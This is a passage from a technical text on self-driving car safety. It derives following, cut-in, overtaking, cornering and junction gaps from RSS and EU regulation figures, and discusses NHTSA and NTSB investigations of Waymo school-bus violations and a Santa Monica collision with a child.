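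These figures are minimums. The vehicle behind would finish braking right at the other car's bumper, so a real car needs extra room. The Commission also treats the threshold as a minimum and says that priority traffic should not have to slow down at all.

The test also assumes that the car moving in keeps its speed, whereas RSS allows for it to brake hard. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the vehicle behind at 30. If the car might brake at 8 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap has to be 81 metres instead of 12. A car that always waited for 81 metres would rarely change lanes in heavy traffic. However, it can make hard braking less likely by moving in when the new lane is clear ahead. If traffic ahead is bunching up, it should wait for the longer gap.

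### When someone else cuts in

The same test also applies with the roles swapped, when another road user cuts in front of the self-driving car. It then gives the latest point at which the other road user can cut in and still leave the car enough time to stop. The European Commission uses it to set which cut-ins a car must handle without crashing.

Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the Commission adds half the build-up time, τ (tau):

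time to collision = Δv/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Half the build-up time is the right amount because a car whose braking rises steadily from zero loses half as much speed during the build-up as it would under full braking. It therefore stops in almost the same distance as a car that waits for half the build-up time and then brakes fully. With the Commission's values, an exact calculation differs by only about two centimetres.

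For most vehicles, the 2022 text of the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s², a response time of 0.1 seconds and a build-up time of 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the threshold is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. For vehicles carrying standing or unbelted passengers, the text assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², because harder braking could throw people to the floor, and a build-up time of 0.12 seconds.

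| Speed difference | Most vehicles | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4.0 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13.1 m) | 2.47 s (27.5 m) |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s (19.5 m) | 3.05 s (42.4 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

The car must avoid the crash if the time to collision is above the figure in the table, measured once the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the car's lane. The rule also covers cyclists and pedestrians moving in the same direction. For them, the Commission assumes braking of 6 m/s² even in a bus with standing passengers. It accepts some risk that a passenger will fall in order to avoid hitting someone outside.

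The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. A motorcyclist who suddenly pulls out from behind a lorry may be visible for less time than that.

A crash after a later cut-in does not breach the rule, because a car with the assumed brakes could not have stopped in time. Suppose a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead at a speed difference of 60 km/h. The time to collision is 1.2 seconds, well under the threshold. The car brakes as hard as the rule assumes and still hits the other vehicle, but at a speed difference of about 34 km/h instead of 60. Even then, the Commission lets the car switch from avoiding the crash to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer, for example by braking in a straight line instead of swerving.

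The thresholds apply in all weather, so they are harder to meet on wet roads. If a wet road limits braking to 4.9 m/s², a car needs 1.95 seconds to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, but the rule requires it to avoid the collision with only 1.64 seconds. The car therefore has to drive more slowly in the rain, so that the speed difference is smaller when another vehicle cuts in.

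The formula relies on time to collision, so it doesn't cover a driver who cuts in at the same speed as the car and then brakes hard. The separate rule about braking vehicles ahead doesn't clearly cover this case either, because it has an exception for cut-ins.

### Overtaking on a two-way road

Choosing a gap badly on a motorway usually forces someone behind to brake, but on a two-way road it can cause a head-on collision. Before pulling out to overtake on a two-way road, the car therefore has to calculate how much clear road it needs.

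Suppose the car is doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the lorry ahead is doing 15 (54 km/h). The car moves out 20 metres behind the lorry and moves back in once it is 20 metres ahead. The lorry is 15 metres long and the car is 5, so the car has to gain 60 metres on the lorry.

time = distance to gain ÷ difference in speed = 60 ÷ (25 − 15) = 6 seconds

The car covers 150 metres in those six seconds. An oncoming vehicle at 25 metres per second also covers 150 metres, so the gap between them shrinks by 300 metres. To be back in its lane two seconds before they would meet, the car needs another 100 metres, so the initial gap must be at least 400 metres.

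Few overtakes go as smoothly as this. A car that has been stuck behind the lorry starts at the lorry's speed. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the pass takes 8.5 seconds. It should move out before it speeds up much, because the 20-metre gap is only just long enough under RSS when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed. If moving out takes three seconds, the car needs 620 metres of clear road.

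| Overtake | Time | Car travels | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry at 54 km/h, car already at 90 km/h | 6 s | 150 m | 400 m |
| Same lorry, car accelerates from 54 km/h | 8.5 s | 188 m | 500 m |
| Same lorry, car moves out first, then accelerates | 11.5 s | 233 m | 620 m |
| Lorry at 72 km/h, car already at 90 km/h | 12 s | 300 m | 700 m |

Overtaking takes much longer when the car is only slightly faster than the vehicle ahead. If a lorry were going 18 km/h faster, the pass would take twice as long, and the car would gain less from it.

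The two-second margin is also rather short. For vehicles approaching head-on, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the distances each needs to respond and stop, and they expect the one on the wrong side to brake harder. Suppose the self-driving car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², while the oncoming driver takes 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². If neither accelerates, they must be 206 metres apart to stop before they meet. Using this distance as the margin would add about 106 metres to every figure in the last column.

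The car can treat an empty road as clear only as far as its sensors can detect oncoming vehicles, because one may be just around a bend or just out of range. If it can reliably detect them only up to 250 metres away, it cannot safely make any of the passes in the table and should stay behind the lorry.

Passing a stopped van in town is much easier. At 10 metres per second, the car needs three seconds to pass a 5-metre van with 10 metres of room before and after it. If oncoming traffic is doing 15 metres per second, 125 metres of clear road is enough, including the two-second margin.

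### The point of no return

If an oncoming vehicle appears while the car is overtaking the lorry, the car can either finish overtaking or drop back. The better choice is whichever uses less road, counting the distance that both the car and the oncoming vehicle travel.

In the six-second overtake above, the car can go back by braking at 6 m/s² to 10 metres per second, letting the lorry draw ahead until there are 5 metres between them, and moving in behind it. If it does this one second after the start, it uses 115 metres of road, compared with 250 to finish overtaking. After four seconds, going back uses 325 metres and finishing uses 100.

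Completing the pass and dropping back use the same distance, 194 metres, after about 2.1 seconds. The car's front bumper is then only about a metre past the back of the lorry. If the car could slow to 5 metres per second, this point would come half a second later, with the bumper not quite halfway along the lorry. In both cases the car should commit to the pass much earlier than a passenger might expect. Braking beside the lorry's cab would keep the car on the wrong side of the road for longer, even though it feels cautious.

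A surprise also does most harm at this point. If an oncoming vehicle appears 150 metres away just as the car reaches it, neither completing the pass nor going back will prevent a collision unless the other driver brakes. The car should therefore check the road again just before committing, and go back if it can no longer see far enough.

Returning to its lane also depends on the space behind the lorry staying open. If another driver has closed up to the lorry, the car has nowhere to return to and is committed to overtaking from the moment it pulls out.

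### Room for cyclists

Under the 2012 edition of Britain's Highway Code, which Harper and colleagues used, drivers should give cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders at least as much room as they would give a car. This rule is little help to a programmer because it doesn't specify a distance.

RSS can supply a minimum passing distance, but only with suitable values. The earlier example gave 0.26 metres for two cars keeping to their lanes, which is too close for passing a cyclist. Cyclists swerve around potholes and drains. If a cyclist might accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² for a second and then take another second to straighten up, the cyclist alone could move a metre sideways. The minimum distance then rises to about 1.2 metres. A gust of wind or the draught from a large vehicle would justify a larger distance.

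A gap of this size usually takes the car out of its lane. If the cyclist's outer elbow is 1.1 metres from the kerb, a car 2 metres wide that leaves a 1.5-metre gap needs 4.6 metres of road. In a lane 3.25 metres wide, it must cross the centre line by 1.35 metres, so it needs clear road ahead as in any other overtake. If the cyclist is travelling at 5 metres per second and the car and oncoming traffic are both travelling at 15, a pass in which the car gains 30 metres on the cyclist needs about 150 metres of clear road, including the two-second margin.

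If the car doesn't have that much clear road, it should follow the cyclist. Squeezing past within the lane would save a few seconds but endanger the cyclist, who is the least likely to survive a mistake. In its examples of how cars should respond, the European Commission similarly suggests that a car yield to and follow a cyclist riding in its lane, but shift sideways within its lane for a cyclist in a dedicated cycle lane.

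### Turning the Highway Code into tests

Harper and colleagues tried to turn the Highway Code's rules on overtaking into *assertions*, conditions that a computer can check against a record of driving. They rephrase each clause as a question about what an observer could measure, and write that question as a database query. A person then has to check that the query still means the same as the clause.

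Some clauses of the code are easy to turn into tests. Drivers should "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake", but the code gives no distance, so the researchers used the car's stopping distance, which is how far it travels while the driver reacts and then brakes. The car fails the test if it is closer than this to the vehicle ahead when it touches the centre line.

The requirement that the road be "sufficiently clear ahead" was harder because it involves calculating the whole overtake. They divided the manoeuvre into pulling out, passing and cutting back in, and derived a minimum distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle. A driver who stays close to the other vehicle and steers sharply needs less road than one who leaves plenty of room, so they calculated the distance for relaxed, nominal and aggressive driving styles.

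They tested the check in simulation on a straight stretch of a Bristol road. A car overtook a parked vehicle at 25 miles per hour while another vehicle approached at the same speed. The overtaking car followed the same path each time, roughly in the nominal style, and only the oncoming vehicle's starting position changed.

| Distance to oncoming vehicle | What happened | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
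|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.4 m | Safe pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 58.3 m | Missed by less than 1 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 35.6 m | Head-on collision | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The nominal check gave the right answer all three times. The aggressive check passed a run in which the vehicles almost collided, because it assumed a quicker manoeuvre than the car made. An outside tester who doesn't know the planned manoeuvre could make the same mistake, so a manufacturer should have to disclose it. Three runs along a fixed path show that the check works in principle, but they are little evidence of how well any self-driving car overtakes. The safe pass and the near miss differed by 18 metres, or 0.8 seconds at these speeds, so overtaking requires fine judgement.

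The researchers also suggest that refusing to overtake is too conservative if the car and the oncoming vehicle stay more than 2.5 seconds apart throughout. When both vehicles are travelling at 25 miles per hour, that gap is 56 metres, close to the 54 metres that RSS requires with the braking values used above. At 90 km/h it is 125 metres, but RSS requires 206. Like the two-second following rule, a fixed time gap is adequate at town speeds but too short on fast roads.

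Their second experiment used a public video of a human driver who began to overtake on a road that looked clear, but a dip and a slight bend hid an oncoming vehicle. When it appeared, the driver gave up and pulled back in. The researchers estimated the vehicles' positions from the images, assumed that everyone was driving at the speed limit, and checked in every frame whether the vehicles were within each other's stopping distances.

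About six seconds into the manoeuvre, three of the four checks failed at once. In better visibility, they would have failed one after another, warning the driver earlier. The researchers trace the error to the start of the overtake, when the driver should have counted only the visible road as clear. Repeating the checks during the pass was still essential, because a car that had checked only once might have continued into a collision.

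The checks also briefly changed back to a pass because light rain had blurred the image of the distant vehicle. A car that responded to every change would have started to abort, resumed overtaking and then aborted again, losing time on the wrong side of the road. It would be safer to make the decision to abort hard to undo.

This method cannot check some of the rules in the Highway Code. Drivers should check their mirrors and blind spot before moving out, but an outside observer cannot tell from a car's path whether it did so. Checking this rule would require the car to report what it perceived and when.

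### Stopped school buses

Some laws forbid passing even when the road is clear. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, usually flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where other drivers cannot see them.

Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, have repeatedly driven past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

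Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new software release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear the road, which overrode the rule against passing.

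Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo said the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

The school district in Austin, Texas, was less confident. It documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up or dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to.

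In the recall report, Waymo said that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This is a weak defence, because sensors cannot detect a child through the bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one of the Austin incidents, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

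The violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

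The car had behaved well until it received the wrong answer. A software update that stops cars from taking into account whether they are in the way would not have prevented this. A wrong "No" could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute, so the car should not treat the two answers the same way. Waymo could, for example, require a second person to confirm a "No", or keep the car stopped for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm.

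On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced the earlier investigation with a *recall query*, a review of whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update on 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate fell.

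The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, though the agency has not concluded that the fix failed. The NTSB is also still investigating. Waymo says its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it has received no citations since March. If so, the later changes may have worked, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

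## Cornering, blocked views and giving way at junctions

After choosing its lane, a car must also choose its speed, and driving at the speed limit is often too fast. The tyres may lose grip on a bend, a parked van may hide someone about to step out, and traffic with priority may arrive before the car has cleared a junction.

### Grip in a bend

A car in a bend accelerates sideways even at a steady speed, because its direction keeps changing. At speed v on a bend of radius r, the sideways acceleration is v²/r. On a flat road the tyres must supply all of it, and the most they can supply is μ·g. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ (mu) is the friction between tyre and road, about 0.8 on dry tarmac and perhaps 0.4 on a very wet surface. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the car can hold the bend:

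v = √(μ·g·r)

On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the maximum cornering speed is 101 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 71 km/h with 0.4. Halving the grip lowers the maximum speed by only 29%, but taking the bend 10% faster requires 21% more grip.

These speeds would alarm passengers and make anyone standing fall over. The European Commission's 2022 text therefore limits acceleration to 2.4 m/s² for vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, unless specific traffic rules apply. This limit allows about 56 km/h on the same bend and 18 km/h on a street corner with a 10-metre radius.

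The limit covers turning and braking combined. The two act at right angles, so the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. A shuttle bus taking the 100-metre bend at 40 km/h uses 1.2 m/s² for turning and can still brake at about 2.1 m/s². The Commission also limits the rate of change of acceleration to 5 m/s³, so the bus needs about half a second to reach the full 2.4 m/s². The bus may exceed both limits in an emergency.

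### Braking while turning

Tyres share their grip between turning and braking in the same way. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on the 100-metre bend, and the friction coefficient is 0.5. The tyres can supply 4.9 m/s² of acceleration in total, and turning uses 4.0 m/s² of it.

braking left = √(4.9² − 4.0²) ≈ 2.8 m/s²

If the car brakes harder than that, it starts to slide towards the outside of the bend. As it slows, turning takes less grip and leaves more for the brakes. A car that uses all the available grip throughout would stop in about 48 metres, compared with 41 on a straight road. If it entered the bend at 80 km/h, the fastest it could go without sliding, it would have no grip left for braking at first and would need 79 metres instead of 50.

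This affects the following distance too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a curved road as if it were straight, with separate limits for braking along the lane and across it. That keeps the mathematics of RSS simple, but on a slippery bend both kinds of braking draw on the same grip. In the earlier example of a wet road at 108 km/h, the safe gap was 60 metres. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the rear car could initially brake at only 4.6 m/s² instead of 4.9, so the gap should be about 68 metres.

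### Tall vehicles

A tall vehicle can tip over before its tyres slide. On a flat road, a rigid vehicle starts to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds g·t/(2h), where t is the distance between its left and right wheels and h is the height of its centre of gravity.

An ordinary car with wheels 1.6 metres apart and a centre of gravity 0.55 metres above the road would tip at a sideways acceleration of about 1.5 g. Its tyres don't have enough grip to reach that, so it slides first. A loaded lorry with wheels 2 metres apart and a centre of gravity 2 metres above the road tips at 0.5 g. On the bend with a 100-metre radius, it would tip at 80 km/h, although dry tarmac would give it enough grip for 101 km/h. Real lorries tip at lower speeds because the body leans outwards and the load may shift.

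A self-driving lorry therefore needs a separate speed limit for tipping, which must not rise when the road dries. It must also account for how its load affects its height and weight, because a bend that is safe when the lorry returns to the depot empty may be dangerous when it leaves loaded.

### Estimating the bend and the grip

Once the car is in a bend, it can easily calculate the radius by dividing its speed by the rate at which its heading changes. A car doing 20 metres per second and turning by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second is on a bend with a 100-metre radius. But the car should slow down before it enters the bend, and slowing gently from 80 to 56 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 63 metres.

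The car has to estimate the curve ahead from a stored map or from the lane markings and road edges its sensors detect. Maps go out of date after roadworks, and cameras cannot see round a hedge. If the map and the sensors indicate different curves, the car should plan for the tighter bend.

Grip is harder to estimate because gentle driving reveals little about it. If a car brakes at 1 m/s² without slipping, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.1, but it could be much higher. Software can compare wheel speed with the car's speed, because a tyre slips more on a slippery surface for the same braking force, but the difference is small until the tyre is close to its limit. Air temperature, rain sensors and camera images of the road give earlier but less direct evidence.

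Overestimating grip has much worse consequences than underestimating it. If a car takes 100 metres of the bend at the highest speed that a friction coefficient of 0.4 allows, when the true value is 0.8, it loses about 1.5 seconds. A car that drives at the limit for 0.8 when the true value is 0.4 leaves the road. The Commission expects a car to slow down for rain and snow but does not give speeds.

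### Stopping within the road it can see

A car that cannot see far must be able to stop within the distance it can see, in case something is lying or standing just beyond. With a view of D metres, a response time of ρ and braking of b, the highest speed is:

v = b·(√(ρ² + 2D/b) − ρ)

The table shows how this speed changes with braking and response time.

| View | 0.5 s response, 6 m/s² braking | 0.5 s response, 4 m/s² braking | 1.5 s response, 6 m/s² braking |
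|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 33 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 58 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 80 m | 101 km/h | 84 km/h | 84 km/h |

At short range, a quick response matters more than good brakes. This gives an automated car an advantage in fog or on a narrow street, provided it uses its quicker response to stop sooner and not only to drive faster.

The view has to be the distance at which the car reliably detects the least visible thing it must avoid, such as a dark tyre on the road at night. It may detect a lorry from several times as far away. On a single-track lane, an oncoming car also needs room to stop. If both cars behave alike, each must be able to stop within half the view, so a 40-metre view allows 46 km/h instead of 69 km/h.

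Bends often limit both sight and grip. If a hedge stands 2.5 metres inside the car's path on the 100-metre bend, the car can see about 45 metres of its path. With friction of 0.5, the tyres would hold at 80 km/h, but the car could stop within those 45 metres only from about 65 km/h or less. A planner that checked only grip would therefore take the bend about 15 km/h too fast.

### People hidden behind parked vehicles

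A person behind a parked van is harder to deal with, because the road ahead looks clear until they step into it. The Commission requires a car to anticipate such situations, and specifically mentions pedestrians and cyclists who are hidden from view.

Planning software can do this with imaginary road users. It finds the areas near the car's path that the sensors cannot see and places an imaginary person or vehicle at the edge of each, moving as fast as is reasonable for that place. It then chooses a speed at which the car could respond in time if any of them were real. As the car moves and its sensors see more, the software removes the imaginary road users it has ruled out.

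Under RSS, the car needs to check only the edge of a hidden area, because anyone further back would take longer to reach the road. The car also takes into account what could fit in that area. Two closely parked cars, for example, can hide a child but not a car travelling at speed.

A child could be behind almost any parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a child running after a ball at 10 km/h, whom the car's camera detects only when the car is 0.3 metres short of the child's path. They say the child needs about 15 metres to stop, though the values they give produce only about 5. With either distance, a child that close to the car's path may be unable to stop in time, so the car must be the one to stop.

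With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car could stop within 0.3 metres only if it were travelling at 2 km/h or less. At 2 km/h, it would take six minutes to pass 200 metres of parked cars, compared with 24 seconds at 30 km/h. If every car drove like this, residential streets would be unusable, and many drivers would overtake the queue.

RSS avoids this by changing who is responsible. On a residential road, the car is not to blame for hitting a pedestrian who was hidden from view if it meets two conditions. First, once the pedestrian becomes visible, the car does not accelerate during its response time and then brakes at the guaranteed rate or harder. Second, the car's average speed between the pedestrian becoming visible and the collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

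Both of them move for the same time, so the second condition means that the car must cover less ground than the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian appears x metres to the side of the car's path and y metres ahead, and the car needs S metres to stop. The worst collision for this comparison is at the point where the car would come to rest. To get there, the pedestrian has to cover √(x² + (S − y)²) metres. The car covers less than that if:

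S < (x² + y²)/(2y)

The right-hand side is smallest when y equals x, and is then x. So the car must be able to stop within a distance equal to its sideways distance from the hiding place. The formula for its speed is the one for a limited view, with x in place of D.

| Distance to the side | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 km/h |
| 2 m | 10 km/h |
| 3 m | 13 km/h |
| 5 m | 19 km/h |

These speeds are practical for a short stretch, though well below the speeds most people drive at. They do not prevent every collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 km/h, two metres from a row of parked cars, and a child appears 1.8 metres ahead and runs straight across at 10 km/h. The car brakes and hits the child at about 5 km/h. Under RSS the child is responsible, because the car's average speed was slightly lower than the child's.

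Few people would blame a seven-year-old for that, and a court might not either. The rule makes more sense as a way to limit harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect that in such a collision the car will be moving much more slowly than the pedestrian, or both will be moving very slowly, so the injuries should not be severe.

Moving further out from a parked vehicle also helps the car see past it. If a child stands half a metre beyond the corner of a parked van and a quarter of a metre back from its side, a camera one metre out from the van can see the child from two metres before the corner, and a camera two metres out can see the child from four metres before it. Moving out also gives the car more room, but it should be done only if the car stays out of oncoming traffic.

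A designer could also vary the assumptions by place and time. A careful driver would expect a child behind a parked car outside a school at half past eight in the morning, but a child is unlikely on an industrial estate at three in the morning.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is based partly on video from the car and a school camera.

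The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h), in clear weather on a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

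Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so that impact would have had more than five times the energy.

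Both the impact speed and the comparison come from Waymo. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but has not published an impact speed. The comparison is still plausible as a claim about reaction time. If the human driver braked as hard as the car, an impact at 14 mph instead of 6 mph would mean the driver started braking about a third of a second later.

Waymo's model puts the human driver in "this same situation", presumably already travelling at 17 mph beside a queue of cars outside a school. The comparison therefore does not address whether 17 mph was too fast, and some attentive drivers would have been going more slowly.

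The Waymo car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph and had first seen her at the same distance. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 253, and stopping from 15 mph takes a drop of only 225. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

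The RSS rule would have been much stricter. With the values used above, a car doing 17 mph must be 8.6 metres to the side of anything that could hide a child. A car two metres from the queue would have had to slow to about 6 mph. Waymo does not claim to follow RSS, and hardly any human driver would go that slowly past a whole queue. But slowing even part of the way from 17 mph to 6 mph would have avoided this collision.

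The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 28 January with its notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact. The notice places the girl behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. A planner might reasonably predict that children would get out of a double-parked or queuing car at that hour.

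The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion either, and Claims Journal reported no result when it mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November. The collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

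In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a newer model driver that it uses as a benchmark for avoiding crashes. ReD is based on research with TU Delft published in *Nature Communications*. A benchmark should also cover how a careful driver approaches places where a pedestrian could be hidden, because once the pedestrian is visible, the outcome depends mostly on the car's speed.

### Turning into and across traffic

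At a junction without traffic lights, a car on the side road has to judge whether it can go before the next vehicle on the main road arrives. The gap test for lane changes also applies here, using the European Commission's figures of a 1.5-second response and 3 m/s² braking for the driver who has priority.

Suppose traffic on the main road is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and the self-driving car pulls out from a standstill. In the worst case, the car has hardly begun to move when a driver on the main road has to respond, so the speed difference is the full 13.9 metres per second.

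time to collision = 13.9 ÷ (2 × 3) + 1.5 = 3.8 seconds

At 50 km/h, that is a gap of 53 metres. If the car is already rolling at 18 km/h when it enters the lane, the speed difference is smaller, so 3.0 seconds is enough.

To avoid making the other driver slow down at all, the car needs a longer gap. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it takes about 7 seconds to reach 50 km/h, and the vehicle behind gains 48 metres on it in that time. Leaving that vehicle a two-second following distance takes another 28 metres, so the gap should be about 76 metres.

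When crossing the main road, the car only has to get out of the way of traffic. A 5-metre car starting from a standstill two metres behind the edge of a 7-metre-wide road has to travel 14 metres to clear it, which takes 3.7 seconds at 2 m/s². If traffic is moving at 50 km/h, the nearest vehicle should be at least 66 metres away to leave a second to spare. A 16.5-metre lorry accelerating at 1 m/s² needs 7.1 seconds to cross, or a gap of 99 metres without any margin. Software tuned on cars would badly underestimate the gap a lorry needs.

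Buildings and parked vehicles often block the view of the main road. A human driver creeps forward until enough of the road is visible, and RSS allows a self-driving car to do the same. The car has to assume a top speed for traffic it cannot see, because no amount of caution would be enough if that traffic could be going at any speed.

For a car leaving a car park onto a street with a 30 km/h limit, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest assuming that nobody exceeds 60 km/h. If someone does and there is a collision, the speeding driver is solely responsible under RSS. The assumed speed matters because, with the Commission's values, a driver needs 24 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 71 metres from 60 km/h. On many streets the view from the edge is shorter than 71 metres, so the car has to pull out slowly enough that approaching drivers have time to see it and room to pass.

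### Right of way is given, not taken

RSS uses priority to determine what a car may expect of others. A car on the main road may drive normally as long as a car on the side road could still stop before entering. Without this rule, traffic on the main road would have to brake for every car approaching from the side, because RSS would treat each one as if it were swerving into the main road at high speed.

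The car on the side road has the opposite duty, to stay slow enough to stop. At 30 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 3 m/s² during that time and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² afterwards, it needs up to 12.6 metres to stop. If it is closer than that to the main road at that speed, it must brake unless the way is clear.

Priority never entitles a car to hit someone who fails to yield. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to traffic lights. A green light gives a car's route priority over routes with a red light, but the car must still brake for another car that is stuck in the junction or runs the red light. If the self-driving car had time to stop and did not, it shares responsibility for the collision, even if the other driver broke the law.

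The rule also covers pedestrians. If someone is waiting at a red light to cross, the car may assume the person will stay on the pavement and need not slow down. If the person steps out and the car has room to stop, it must stop. If it doesn't have room, the car is not responsible under RSS.

On residential streets, pedestrians have priority over cars, and the car must allow for a person who is standing still to start moving. If that person accelerates at 2 m/s² for a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at the same rate, they could move half a metre. The car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around where the person was standing.

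The weak point is the assumption that people without priority will wait. This is reasonable for an adult at a signal-controlled crossing on a fast road, where slowing for everyone on the pavement would bring traffic to a crawl. It is much less so for a group of children or someone looking at a phone. A car that slows slightly for them loses a second or two but can still stop if it needs to.

The car also may not know where another vehicle is going. A driver approaching a junction without indicating might turn or go straight on. RSS requires the car to check every possible route, which is safe but can make it wait for a driver who was never going to cross its path.

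### When the traffic lights fail

If the traffic lights at a junction are dark, the rules for drivers depend on local law. Drivers in California must treat the junction as an all-way stop, while those in Britain treat it as an unmarked junction, where nobody has priority.

A self-driving car has to recognise when a traffic light has failed. If its camera detects no lit signal, low sun or a lorry may be obscuring a working light. If the stored map shows a traffic light there, the car should never treat a missing signal as green. It should slow down enough to stop at the line, which is the right response to a failed light and causes only a short delay if the light is working. If a police officer is directing traffic, the car must obey the officer.

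Under RSS, when neither route has priority, two cars are at a safe distance if both could still stop before their paths cross. This keeps them from colliding but does not settle which should go first. At an all-way stop, the car that arrived first usually goes first, but drivers also wave each other through or edge forward to show that they intend to go. A self-driving car that waited for everyone else to stop completely could wait a long time in heavy traffic. Instead, it can also edge forward, slowly enough to stop almost at once, and continue only when the others have visibly yielded.

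A car can also request help from a remote operator, which works well when a single light has failed. But in a power cut, the lights at every junction in a district may fail at once, and requests from a whole fleet could overwhelm its operators. KQED reported that Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and that the company suspended its service. A car that operates in a city therefore needs to be able to cross a junction on its own when the lights are out, and a company should test what happens when its whole fleet has to do this at the same time.

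## Emergency braking and stopping when the system cannot continue

A car that keeps its distance, chooses its gaps well and slows for blind corners will rarely have to brake hard, but it must still be able to. An emergency stop to avoid a collision takes two or three seconds, and afterwards the car usually drives on. The car must also stop when a failed part, a crash or conditions outside its design domain prevent it from continuing the trip. It then usually has more time, and the main question is where to stop.

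### From detection to standstill

In an emergency stop, the car first has to detect an obstacle and confirm that it is real and in its path. The software then decides to brake, the brakes build up force, and the car slows at a steady rate until it stops.

The table shows these phases for a car travelling at 50 km/h. It uses the values the European Commission assumes for cut-ins, including full braking of 6 m/s². It also allows 0.3 seconds for detection, which is three frames from a camera that takes ten a second.

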